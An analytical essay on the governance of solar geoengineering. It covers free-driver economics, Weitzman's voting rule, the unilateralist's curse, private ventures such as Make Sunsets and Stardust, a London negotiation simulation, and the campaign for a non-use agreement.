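A town can refuse to host an experiment, but a government with its own airfields and aircraft could start stratospheric aerosol injection alone and change everyone else's climate along with its own. Whether any government would do so depends partly on the cost. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman roughly estimated that offsetting the warming projected for this century would cost $8 billion a year. He thought any determined country with even a medium-sized economy could manage it, as long as nobody opposed it.

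### The free driver

Cutting emissions is expensive, and a country that cuts its own gets only a small part of the benefit. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, so the world does too little, which economists call the free-rider problem. Solar geoengineering has nearly the opposite problem. A single actor, called a free driver, can cheaply impose its preferred amount of cooling on everyone else, so the world may be cooled too much.

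Countries also disagree about whether cooling is good. One country might welcome half a degree of cooling but object to two degrees, while another might object even to half a degree. Weitzman invented the word "gob" for something that can be good or bad depending on who gets it and how much.

Suppose several countries can each add cooling at almost no cost, and nobody can remove it. Any country that wants more than the current amount adds some, until the country that wants the most is satisfied. All the others then have more than they wanted, even if no country was hostile or reckless.

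Weitzman assumed that nobody could take the cooling away, because he thought reversing someone else's programme would be difficult. This assumption matters a great deal. He expected that if reversal were free, the result would be anarchy, with no settled temperature.

### Five countries and four rules

An invented case makes it easier to compare ways of deciding. Five countries with equal populations want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5°C of cooling. There is no programme yet, and whatever they choose applies to all of them.

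If any country may act alone, the result is 1.5°C of cooling. If a majority must approve each increase, the result is 0.5°C, because three countries want at least that much and only two want more. Requiring four votes out of five gives 0.2°C. Requiring unanimity gives none, because one country wants no cooling.

The table shows the total gap, across all countries, between the cooling each country wanted and the cooling it got. The first version of the total counts a degree of overcooling and a degree of undercooling as equally bad, the second counts overcooling as three times as bad, and the third counts undercooling as three times as bad.

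| Who must approve more cooling | Result | Total loss, equally bad | Total loss, overcooling worse | Total loss, undercooling worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one country | 1.5°C | 4.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Three of five | 0.5°C | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Four of five | 0.2°C | 2.4 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| All five | 0°C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

If overcooling is worse, the free driver does by far the most damage, and unanimity does almost as well as the best rule. If undercooling is worse, unanimity does worst, and the free driver does slightly better than majority rule. The case for a veto therefore depends on which error is worse, which is much of what people disagree about. A government worried about its monsoon and one worried about lethal heat could disagree about a veto and both be reasoning correctly.

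The result of a unanimity rule also depends on the starting point. It gives zero cooling here only because no programme exists yet. If a free driver had already imposed 1.5°C of cooling, and any change needed everyone's agreement, the free driver could veto a reduction. The demand for full global consensus in the letter against SCoPEx therefore favours people who want no cooling only until a programme starts.

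### Weitzman's voting rule

Weitzman proposed a permanent international assembly in which each country's votes would be proportional to its population. Increasing the amount of cooling would need three quarters of the votes, while reducing it would need only one quarter. An executive would carry out the decisions and penalise countries that ignored them, and a judicial body would settle disputes.

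The three-quarters figure follows from how bad the two mistakes are. Imagine that the assembly is considering a slight increase. Call the share of people who want more cooling *s*. Each degree of overcooling costs a person *o*, and each degree of undercooling costs a person *u*. The increase helps the people who want more by *s* × *u* per degree, and hurts everyone else by (1 − *s*) × *o*. It reduces the total loss if the first amount is larger, which is true when

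*s* > *o* / (*o* + *u*).

The best level of cooling is the highest one that at least a certain share of people want to reach or exceed. If overcooling is three times as bad as undercooling, that share is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%, an ordinary majority.

The formula works in the five-country case. As cooling rises from zero to 0.2°C, four countries each gain 1 per degree and one loses 3, so the increase is worthwhile. Beyond 0.2°C, three countries each gain 1 per degree and two each lose 3, so further cooling is not. Voting also stops at 0.2°C, because four countries have enough votes to raise the level (80%) and three do not (60%). If the level started at 0.5°C, the two countries that want less could lower it to 0.2°C with their 40% of the votes. The country that wants no cooling has only 20%, which is not enough to lower it further.

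The rule also gives countries little reason to exaggerate. If the five averaged their wishes, the result would be 0.6°C, and the keenest country could raise it to 0.9°C by claiming to want 3°C. Under Weitzman's rule, the same lie would leave the result at 0.2°C.

But the proof assumes that everyone's losses rise in a straight line and in the same proportions, and Weitzman admitted that he had no strong foundation for this. Suppose the hottest country's loss from each missing degree is 10 instead of 1, because the heat there kills people. Total loss is now smallest at 0.8°C. The vote still produces 0.2°C, because the result depends on how many people want more cooling, not on how badly they need it.

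Somebody also has to decide how much worse overcooling is than undercooling. Weitzman chose a ratio of three to one "somewhat arbitrarily" and acknowledged that a more cautious person might want a four-fifths majority and a bolder person a two-thirds majority. He wrote that, ideally, a constitutional convention would settle the figure before countries knew how it would affect them. But many countries already have a fair idea of whether they need cooling, and someone would have to decide who attended the convention.

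If votes were allocated by population, India and China, which have about a third of the world's people, could together block any increase and force any reduction, while a small island state losing its land to the sea would have almost no votes. The model also leaves out the risk of termination shock. Because a reduction needs only a quarter of the votes, a bloc could suddenly cut a programme that was masking a full degree of warming. A real assembly would need a limit on how quickly it could reduce the cooling.

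The biggest practical difficulty with Weitzman's proposal is that a free driver has no obvious reason to join, since it already gets exactly what it wants by acting alone. Weitzman wrote, "I do not have a good answer to this question", and thought his proposal was almost surely naive. People who doubt that fair global governance of the technology is possible would agree that it is naive.

He did think a vote on cooling might be slightly easier to arrange than a treaty on emissions, because countries would not first have to bargain over who pays. This seems right as long as nobody asks for compensation. If the winners had to pay the losers, as Rayner and colleagues wanted, countries would still have to do much of that bargaining.

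### The unilateralist's curse

A free driver wants something different from everyone else, but *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that actors who all want the same thing can make a similar mistake. In one of its examples, any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet with sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead.

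All twenty actors might care only about the common good, but each has to estimate the value of the action and will get it a little wrong. In the paper's model, each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and the actor proceeds if the estimate is above zero.

Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor proceeds only if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The probability that five independent actors all hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so at least one proceeds 58% of the time. With ten actors, the figure is 82%.

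The harm in the model comes from letting the actor with the most optimistic estimate decide, even though no actor is selfish or biased towards acting. The more actors there are, the further the most optimistic estimate is likely to be from the truth. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated the item's value.

Vetoes create the opposite problem, because one mistaken party can block a good action. If an action is worth +1, each veto-holder has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so at least one of five blocks it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and who had to stay because one giantess refused. SCoPEx faced the problem on a small scale, since it needed approval from both Harvard's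 committee and the Swedish company.

Calculating the same model for other rules shows what a group of five gives up by choosing one over another.

| Who must approve | Chance that an action worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that an action worth +1 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three of five | 3% | 3% |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five | 0.01% | 58% |

Majority voting works well both for preventing harmful actions and for allowing good ones. Requiring a fourth vote nearly eliminates harmful actions, but the group then rejects almost a fifth of the good ones. That trade-off could be sensible if the harm would be permanent.

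If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a veto and made independent errors of this size, an action worth +1 would almost never pass, and even an action worth +3 would fail about 23% of the time. Failing to win universal consent would therefore be weak evidence that a proposal was bad. People might still be entitled to require universal consent, but anyone who demands it should admit how many good proposals it would block.

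The assumption of independent errors probably exaggerates the differences between the rules. Governments consult many of the same scientists and climate models, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If all five actors' errors were identical, every rule in the table would fail 16% of the time. Free drivers would then be less dangerous than these figures imply, and majorities less reliable.

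Local vetoes are weak because a research team that one town turns away can try another. In the model, if ten towns each had a 16% chance of wrongly approving a harmful test, there would be an 82% chance that at least one approved it.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for cases where several people, each acting for the common good, could start or spoil a project alone. Under this principle, each person should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

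The simplest way to keep an overly optimistic actor from going ahead alone is to share evidence, although people often still disagree after seeing all of it. Another is for each actor to be more cautious in private. An actor whose decision makes the difference is probably the most optimistic of the group, so each actor should estimate the action's value on the assumption that it is the most optimistic. The paper works this out for actions whose true values average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If there are two actors, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and if there are four, only if it reaches 1. The actors don't need to talk to each other, but they need to know roughly how many others could act and how large everyone's errors are likely to be, which real governments could only guess.

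The remaining approach is for actors to defer to the group while keeping their own opinions, which the paper describes as "comply in action, defy in thought". An actor could follow existing laws, propose a majority vote and abide by it, or, if a vote is impossible, act only if it believes a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would help, because the tallest person is no more likely than anyone else to be too optimistic.

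Galileo's refusal to conform is an awkward objection. The Catholic Church told him to stop promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, and it is hard to wish that he had obeyed. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the rebels who succeeded and forget the ones who did harm. They add that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction. They also suggest that humanity may just have been lucky, which is possible, but the same explanation would fit almost any historical record.

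The reply about deference may apply to small geoengineering experiments. SPICE, SCoPEx and the Alameda study all ended early under public pressure, so the field may already be biased against such experiments, and if so, more conformity could make things worse. This argument does not extend to deployment, which nobody has tried and which would be much harder to undo.

Another objection is that the principle gives different answers depending on who gets a vote. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. Many members of the public might have voted in favour, but they could not have leaked the documents themselves.

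Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the voters should be those able to act or everyone affected, though they note that those able to act are easier to identify. If only they could vote, a country that never developed solar geoengineering because it thought it was a bad idea would have no vote, and the remaining voters would be disproportionately enthusiasts. The all-affected principle would give everyone a vote, including people whose governments own no suitable aircraft.

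Bostrom and colleagues also worry that the principle would help powerful groups to coordinate. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would prefer to see fall apart. Likewise, five governments that agreed to vote among themselves might avoid the mistakes of the most optimistic member. But the vote would not by itself give them the right to decide for everybody else, and it might make them much better at imposing their decision.

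### Make Sunsets, Stardust and ARIA

Make Sunsets resembles a unilateralist from the model in that it launched its balloons on its own judgement that the world needed cooling. In January 2023, after the first launches, Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, objecting that the company had given no notice and obtained no consent from the government or nearby communities.

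The company's effect as a free driver is negligible, though. Rivero reported in the Washington Post article *Private companies have raised millions to block the sun* that Make Sunsets had released just over 240 pounds (about 110 kg) of sulfur dioxide that year. That is roughly a ninety-millionth of the material that the Royal Society thinks 1°C of cooling would take each year.

The launch had a larger effect on politics than on the climate. The announcement that Mexico would prohibit experiments also affected careful researchers who might have wanted to work there. This political effect better illustrates the unilateralist's curse, because one optimistic company changed the conditions for a whole field and other researchers had no chance to object before the launch.

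Stardust Solutions is a more serious business. According to the personal website *The world this wiki*, the Israeli start-up first raised $15 million, then another $60 million in October 2025. In May 2026 it published preprints describing its particles, tiny spheres of amorphous silica. Another version has a core of calcium carbonate, the material SCoPEx was meant to test. The company presents itself to governments as an "end-to-end" supplier.

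Since early 2026 Stardust has also worked with climate scientists at the University of Leeds. According to the university's *Scientific advisory for Solar Radiation Modification*, they will use a climate model to study how the choice of particle and the way aircraft inject it affect the stratosphere and the climate. Independent modelling could expose a problem the company would prefer not to find, but it would also help the company design a better product.

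Stardust could make a free driver more likely without becoming one itself. If it succeeds, a government that has no particles or delivery system could buy them, which would increase the number of actors able to proceed alone. In the curse model, going from five to ten such actors raises the chance of a harmful decision from 58% to 82%. Selling to governments is still better than launching without them, because governments answer to their citizens. But a buyer would not answer to people elsewhere whose rain might change.

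Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), by contrast, has 22 projects and £57 million of public money for research on cooling the climate, according to a report by The Times that uncutnews.ch's *Britische Wissenschaftler wollen Salzwasser in die Atmosphäre schießen* reproduces in German. Stardust alone has raised roughly as much.

One ARIA project studies marine cloud brightening at the University of Manchester, where Hugh Coe's team sprays salt water inside a three-storey steel chamber. The team plans to spray next in an enclosed space, such as a polytunnel, and then outdoors in 2028 and 2029 if ARIA and an independent panel approve. Each outdoor test would last a few minutes and cover a few kilometres at most.

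These are stage gates of the kind Rayner and colleagues wanted, and they make ARIA far less unilateralist than Make Sunsets. British voters can complain about ARIA to their member of Parliament. Most of the people materially affected by a test that drifts a few kilometres along the British coast could do this, but it would not be enough for deployment, which would affect people in other countries.

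### How hard it would be to act alone

Cost estimates make a lone deployment look easier than it would be. Gernot Wagner, a climate economist at Columbia Business School, told Rivero that no Silicon Valley venture capitalist could do it, and that even a billionaire with hundreds of billions of dollars would eventually run out of money. However, at Weitzman's figure of $8 billion a year, $200 billion would last 25 years.

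The aircraft are a bigger obstacle. Nobody could hide the 1,800 take-offs a day needed for 1°C of cooling, so the operator would also need other governments to tolerate the flights.

*Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, likewise reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. The political scientist Joshua Horton called the fear that they would a "myth of unilateralism" in the title of a 2011 article.

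Lone action could also be less centralised. *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (Reynolds and Wagner, 2019) explored the idea that non-state actors might use large numbers of small high-altitude balloons. No government could stop this by grounding a single fleet. But cooling the planet by 1°C would take about ninety million companies operating at the rate Rivero reported for Make Sunsets.

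Other countries might also try to counteract the geoengineering. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker et al., 2018) discusses counter-geoengineering, in which a country either warms the planet to offset the cooling or neutralises the particles. The newsletter Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) describes a modelling study of the second method. Coarse grains of calcite made the reflective particles grow and fall out faster, which reduced their effect by about 30% when both sides continued their programmes.

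That would weaken a free driver without stopping it. In the five-country case, a 30% reduction would cut 1.5°C of cooling to about 1.05°C, which is still more cooling than four of the five countries want. The free driver might then inject more to make up the difference. The threat of such a contest might persuade the free driver to negotiate before starting, but it might equally encourage both sides to prepare in secret.

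A desperate government might still act alone. Legal Planet's *What if someone just does it?* (2021) argues that a nation facing a threat to its existence may not be deterred by having only crude knowledge of the technology, and that such a programme would be less effective and riskier than one that followed years of research. The US intelligence agencies' 2021 estimate on climate change, quoted in The Wire China (2022), warned of an increasing chance that countries would test and deploy the technology unilaterally. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes states and companies as increasingly focused on gaining a strategic edge.

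A small group of powerful countries seems more plausible than one country acting alone. Katharine Ricke, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Ken Caldeira modelled this in a 2013 paper that Weitzman cites. They used climate model results for different regions and let countries form coalitions strong enough to set the temperature. Members had a reason to keep other countries out, because newcomers would want a different amount of cooling, whereas emissions treaties struggle to get countries to join. Coalitions therefore tended to be just large enough to have the power to deploy.

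For example, suppose any three of the five countries are strong enough to deploy, and the ones that want 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5°C form a coalition that decides by majority. They choose 0.8°C. Admitting the other two would lower the level to 0.5°C, so the members that want 0.8 and 1.5°C vote to exclude them. The member that wants 0.5°C would rather let them in and could threaten to leave, so the coalition might not last. While it lasted, it would follow democratic procedures, but two fifths of the people affected would have no vote.

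### The simulation in London

In September 2026 a few dozen scientists, military officers, former officials and experts on international relations met at Queen Mary University of London to play out a negotiation over solar geoengineering. Danielle Young, who teaches international relations at the University of Leeds, organised the exercise. TecnoAndroid's *Geoingegneria solare, a Londra un gioco di guerra finisce male* describes it as the first of a series, and Ziua News' *Efectul Chemtrails* (2026) reports that the British government funded it.

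The players represented governments, campaign groups, Indigenous groups and technology companies at an imaginary UN committee. The committee met in the present, in September 2027 and in September 2028, and none of the players knew all the facts.

The American and Chinese players refused any rules that might restrict their research or give the other side an advantage, according to Chip.pl's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026). Reports of suspicious research flights led to accusations, and the players abandoned the talks. Some of the suspicions were false, but delegates left believing their rivals had secret programmes.

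News of climate disasters in the later rounds changed few minds, and the players often ignored the scientific advice. Colleen Golja, the climate researcher who advised them, had expected everyone to agree on ethical research for the good of humanity, and admitted she had been badly wrong. The final round also ended without an agreement.

A single run of the game cannot show how likely real negotiations are to fail, and the organisers stressed that it was not a prediction. They had also put conflict into the scenario, including a fictional campaign group that took money from the fossil fuel industry and obstructed cooperation. The title of the Polish article claims that the exercise led to war, but the article describes only accusations and failed talks.

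It does illustrate a problem with vetoes that is easy to miss in the models. Each of the two great powers could veto a rule, but doing so left both countries free to carry on with their research. To restrain a free driver, a veto has to apply to the cooling itself, because a veto over the rules protects the free driver. The Indigenous groups and campaigners took part, but the outcome depended mainly on two of the players.

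### What people in different countries want

Voting rules depend on people's preferences, and so far the best evidence of these comes from surveys. Masahiro Sugiyama led a survey of university students in six Asia-Pacific countries. Students in China, India and the Philippines were more open to stratospheric aerosol injection than those in Australia, Japan and South Korea, though students are not typical of their countries.

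A much larger study is *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies across the Global North and Global South* (2024), by Chad Baum, Livia Fritz, Sean Low and Benjamin Sovacool. They surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries, using nationally representative samples of about a thousand per country. People in poorer countries supported climate intervention technologies, including solar geoengineering, more strongly and expected more benefit from them. The populations of these countries were younger and felt more threatened by climate change, which helped explain the difference.

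The same people were also more worried that these technologies would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that solar geoengineering would divide its risks unequally between rich and poor countries. Opponents of research therefore cannot assume that the global South rejects the technology, nor can supporters treat a favourable survey answer as permission.

Most respondents also knew little about the subject, so their answers could change as they learn more. The surveys asked about support in general, not about how many tenths of a degree of cooling people would choose or who should control the aircraft. A person in Manila may well want the cooling but not want the US government, the Chinese government or a start-up to decide how much.

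## The call for a non-use agreement

Countries that cannot agree on who should set the world's temperature might still agree that nobody should. Frank Biermann, a political scientist at Utrecht University, and fifteen co-authors proposed this in January 2022. Their paper, *Solar geoengineering*, asked governments to sign an international non-use agreement, promising not to develop or deploy the technology.

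A campaign called the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement began the same day. The geographer Hulme announced in *International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* that he had joined more than 60 climate scientists and governance scholars in launching it. By the spring of 2026, it listed more than 545 academics from 67 countries and over 2,000 organisations as supporters.

### The five commitments

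A government that signed the agreement would promise to:

1. stop its funding agencies from supporting the development of solar geoengineering, at home or through international institutions;
2. ban outdoor experiments in areas under its jurisdiction;
3. refuse patents on the technology, including supporting equipment such as refitted aircraft;
4. not deploy the technology if somebody else develops it;
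5. object when international institutions treat planetary solar geoengineering as a policy option, including in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

Biermann and colleagues say that the agreement would not prohibit climate research as such. They expect little difficulty in distinguishing it from solar geoengineering research, because a solar geoengineering project's purpose is usually clear from its funding application or, as with SCoPEx, the project needs public approval.

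Modelling seems harder to classify than the agreement's proponents allow. A scientist who simulates the eruption of Pinatubo is doing climate research. She may then use the same model to study where aircraft should inject sulfur to keep the tropical rain belt in place. Those results would help someone plan a programme, but they would also help a government in the Sahel object to a bad plan. A funding agency could reasonably classify the second study as either climate research or development of geoengineering.

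The fifth commitment is the most awkward for academics to defend. A government could object to the IPCC recommending solar geoengineering without objecting to the IPCC assessing its risks, but the wording allows both objections. The campaign denies that it wants to silence anyone, and its supporters have written a great deal about the subject. The commitment would be easier to defend if it explicitly allowed the IPCC to keep assessing the evidence.

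A non-use agreement could be either a ban or a moratorium, because Biermann and colleagues left open whether signatories would give up the technology permanently or for a time. A ban, unlike a moratorium, sets no conditions for ending it, although the states that made it can repeal it. "Non-use" describes what signatories give up, which is the technology and most of the steps towards it. Biermann and colleagues also suggested exceptions for some local techniques, such as making surfaces on the ground more reflective.

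### The argument for ruling it out now

The reasoning behind the proposal runs roughly as follows:

1. Solar geoengineering would be fair only if all countries had effective control over it for as long as it lasted, with special protection for the most vulnerable.
2. Existing institutions cannot supply that control, and states are unlikely to build institutions that can.
3. Research and development make deployment more likely.
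4. States should therefore rule out deployment now and stop developing the technology.

The control in the first premise has to be extensive because somebody would have to decide where to inject the particles, how much to cool the planet and for how long, and who would pay for any harm. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and are least able to cope with a mistake. Biermann and colleagues therefore want the most vulnerable nations to have a collective veto, because they think consulting poor countries would not be enough. A veto would protect a small island state much more than Weitzman's assembly would.

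The argument for the second premise reviews the institutions that might control deployment. The UN General Assembly includes every country but cannot bind them. The UN Environment Assembly has a limited mandate, and the UN climate convention is too weak to control deployment. The Security Council can bind states, but its five permanent members have vetoes, so it could never act against any of them. If each country had one vote, the United States and Russia would probably refuse to take part. A fair programme would therefore need new organisations with "unprecedented enforcement powers", and no such organisations exist.

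This is hard to fault as a description of present institutions, but the first two premises establish only that deployment would be unfair. Many things governments do are unfair by this standard, including emitting the carbon dioxide that led to interest in solar geoengineering. The argument must also show that an unfair programme would be worse than what would happen without one.

### Whether democracies could run a programme

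Critics had worried about solar geoengineering's effect on democracy long before 2022. In *Why solar radiation management geoengineering and democracy won't mix* (2013), Szerszynski and colleagues gave four reasons why it would strain liberal democracies. Its uneven and uncertain effects would cause conflicts within existing institutions. Its planetary scale would require autocratic government. People would have several shifting motives for using it, and economic interests would come to shape it.

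Termination shock makes the claim about autocracy more plausible than it may sound. Voters can normally end a policy by voting out the government that adopted it. But if a programme were masking a full degree of warming, a new government could not safely ground its aircraft, so whoever ran the programme would have a good reason to shield it from elections.

Joshua Horton, Steve Rayner, David Keith and colleagues rejected the incompatibility argument in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (2018). They denied that a technology's physical features determine the politics it requires. Democracies keep some long-running decisions out of daily politics without becoming autocracies. For example, a parliament can set up a central bank, give it an inflation target and change the law if it dislikes the results.

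But a central bank answers to one parliament, and there is no world parliament. A better example for Horton's side is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. If its members cannot reach consensus on tightening the limits on a chemical, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds even countries that voted against it. Developing countries therefore have a collective veto over decisions about the whole planet's atmosphere, much as Biermann and colleagues demand, although they cite the treaty only as a precedent for banning something.

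The Montreal Protocol is a limited precedent because its members broadly wanted less damage to the ozone layer, and industry found substitutes for most of the chemicals. Countries deciding on a temperature would want different temperatures. Still, the treaty is evidence that a voting rule could protect poor countries and also be acceptable to rich ones.

The claim that today's institutions could not run solar geoengineering fairly has much better support than the stronger claim that the technology is inherently incompatible with democracy, which is probably wrong. Biermann and colleagues need only the weaker claim, and they write that the technology is not governable "in the current context". But if the problem is present institutions, the natural remedy is a moratorium that ends when better ones exist, and a permanent ban would need some further reason.

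### Whether research makes deployment more likely

Funding for solar geoengineering research rose from about $35 million in 2010–2014 to over $110 million in 2020–2024, according to the UN Environment Programme's issues note *Solar Radiation Modification* (2025). This doesn't show that deployment is closer, since people also fund research into things they hope never to use. Biermann and colleagues worry that each new programme and assessment makes solar geoengineering look more like an ordinary part of climate policy. They also expect energy companies and oil-dependent countries to use the prospect of cheap cooling to argue for delaying emissions cuts.

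They may be right about both, but research could still be worthwhile even if it makes deployment more likely. Defenders of research argue that limited, open studies would help governments avoid ill-informed or unilateral use. An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that, with no research and no agreement, there is a 10% chance that some government eventually deploys a crude programme, causing 100 units of damage. Research would halve the damage but raise the chance of deployment to 15%. A non-use agreement would end the research, so any programme would still be crude, but deployment would be less likely if the agreement worked.

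| Policy | Chance of deployment | Damage if it happens | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research, no agreement | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Research | 15% | 50 | 7.5 |
| Non-use agreement that works | 4% | 100 | 4 |
| Non-use agreement that likely users ignore | 10% | 100 | 10 |

In this example, research is better than doing nothing as long as it less than doubles the chance of deployment. A non-use agreement is better than research only if it brings the chance below 7.5%, so its value depends almost entirely on whether it restrains the governments most tempted to act. Nobody knows the real numbers. The example also favours the campaign by assuming that every deployment is harmful. If some programmes would prevent more suffering than they caused, the case for research would be stronger.

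The campaign's best reply is that the worst risks do not come from gaps in knowledge. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026), by a group led by the lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, argues that finer models of aerosols cannot settle who would control the planet's temperature or what recourse victims would have. That is true, but the political problem depends partly on physical questions. For instance, a compensation fund would be much easier to agree on if scientists could tell which droughts a geoengineering programme had caused. Biermann and colleagues doubt that scientists ever could, and they might be right, but somebody would have to do research to find out.

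Supporters of non-use often point to weapons treaties. Gupta, Biermann and colleagues note in *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* that the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits research aimed at making such weapons. This has not harmed chemistry much, which is a good answer to anyone who fears that a non-use agreement would harm atmospheric science. But the convention has two weaknesses as a model for solar geoengineering. First, some people think solar geoengineering might save the people exposed to it, whereas nobody thinks this of a nerve agent. Second, the convention lets states study chemical weapons to protect themselves, while the five commitments contain no equivalent exception for a country that wants to detect or counteract another country's programme.

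### Precaution and the risks of a ban

In May 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published a working paper on solar geoengineering. The paper, whose findings de Richter (2026) copied to a mailing list in *UNEP*, concluded that current knowledge does not support the technology as a viable response to climate change and that none of the methods is ready to deploy. But it accepted "limited scientific inquiry" under globally coordinated oversight, and added that precaution "does not mean paralysis". Experts had mixed reactions, according to SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts*.

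The campaign replied in July that UNEP had the precautionary principle backwards. It argued that the principle restrains people who want to do something dangerous while the science is uncertain, so it cannot justify small experiments to learn more. The reply cites recent advisory opinions from three international courts. The most useful to the campaign is from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters. If that rule applied here, developers would have to prove that the technology was safe and governable.

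The legal argument is a serious one about deployment, but it applies less well to small experiments. Releasing two kilograms of chalk would not cause the irreversible harm the principle is meant to prevent, unless the release counts as part of a later programme. The courts were also not ruling on solar geoengineering. The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion addressed states' obligations to one another over climate change, and the campaign quotes its duty to prevent serious harm, which also applies to greenhouse gases.

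The main objection to a ban is that it also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them. If emissions fall too slowly and heat becomes lethal in parts of South Asia, a world that had ruled out solar geoengineering would have no tested way to cool the region quickly. People there would suffer from a decision made elsewhere, just as they would if someone else's geoengineering weakened their monsoon.

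The campaign answers that the dangers of warming are a reason to cut emissions, and it rejects weighing one speculative risk against another. This is sensible advice for governments today, but it is less helpful to people in a heatwave in 2050 if governments failed to cut emissions in 2030.

Most people accept some moral difference between harming people and failing to help them, and it would usually favour a ban. But in many cases, the countries that would be declining to help caused the warming. This gives them less excuse, just as someone who pushes a person into the water has less excuse than a bystander for refusing to try a risky rescue.

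Governments could lift a ban on deployment quickly, but ending a large programme quickly would cause termination shock. This is also a good reason to wait before deploying. It is a weaker reason to ban development, because a government that lifted such a ban in an emergency might have nothing to deploy for years, or only something crude. A moratorium on deployment alone would therefore leave future people more options than the full non-use agreement would.

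### What governments have decided

The closest thing to a global rule is a decision on geoengineering that the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted in 2010. Under the decision, no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and governments have properly considered its environmental, social, economic and cultural effects. Gupta and colleagues point out that the decision exempts small studies in a "controlled setting" if researchers need specific data and thoroughly assess the possible effects beforehand.

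Campaigners call this a de facto moratorium, and it has the form of one. But it has little legal force, since it only invites governments to follow its guidance, and the United States has never ratified the convention. It is also unclear whether a plume of chalk at 20 kilometres counts as being in a controlled setting. The decision treats better science as a condition for going ahead and protects some of the research that might supply it, whereas the non-use proposal's second commitment would ban outdoor experiments of any size.

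Since then, states have struggled to agree even on studying geoengineering. In 2019 a draft resolution at the UN Environment Assembly would have had UNEP carry out a cautionary assessment of it. The United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked the resolution, according to Biermann and colleagues.

Switzerland and Monaco tried again for the February 2024 session. According to the newspaper Dawn, their original draft proposed an expert group to report on the technology's possible applications, risks and ethics. Delegates withdrew the draft after several days of discussion, which *Solar geoengineering rejected at 6th UN Environment Assembly* (Njagi, 2024) describes as a rejection. Some opponents feared that the technology would let big polluters escape responsibility. African countries wanted any resolution to recognise their own call for non-use, and Mexico wanted the world to condemn unauthorised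 releases like those of Make Sunsets.

The two drafts failed for nearly opposite reasons. In 2019 powerful states stopped a cautious assessment. In 2024 much of the resistance came from countries that wanted tighter restrictions and thought an expert group might make the technology seem legitimate. Both times, people who wanted to know more were left without an assessment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has since recommended a global review of solar geoengineering alongside emissions cuts, which seems very similar to the report that states could not agree to commission.

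African governments have gone furthest towards non-use. In August 2023 the African Ministerial Conference on the Environment called for "a global governance mechanism for non-use". The ministers repeated the call in 2025 and urged African states to seek a resolution at the UN General Assembly. Vanuatu has also backed the idea, and the European Parliament asked the EU in December 2023 to initiate an agreement.

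Little came of this at the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025. *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) reports that solar geoengineering was not on the formal agenda, no government tabled a draft resolution, and the assembly took no decision. People discussed it in hallways and side events instead.

The most important recent decision came on 21 April 2026, when EU foreign ministers approved the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* (2026). In one paragraph near the end, they called for full application of the precautionary principle, close monitoring of projects and a moratorium on deployment, but did not mention non-use. They also said the EU would keep discussing international rules, "including research related aspects", which left room for experiments.

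This was close to what the EU's scientific advisers had recommended. Climate Home News' *EU should push for global deal to curb solar geoengineering, advisors say* reports that they advised preventing deployment while allowing limited outdoor research. In *From moratorium to mandate*, the Centre for Future Generations welcomed the ministers' decision as a timely signal, since a market for the technology was already forming.

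The ministers did not say what would end their moratorium. They described it as in line with the 2010 biodiversity decision, which does state conditions, so perhaps they meant to adopt those. If there is no agreement on what would end a moratorium, it can become a ban even though no one has argued for one.

Some governments have acted alone. *Three Pathways to Nonuse Agreement(s) on Solar Geoengineering*, by VanDeveer, Biermann and colleagues, describes Mexico's response to Make Sunsets as an immediate national ban, though the environment ministry had only announced that it intended to impose one. In the United States, Tennessee passed a law in 2024 against releasing substances into the air to affect temperature, weather or sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. Some of the support for these laws came from people who falsely believe that aircraft already spray the population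 with chemicals.

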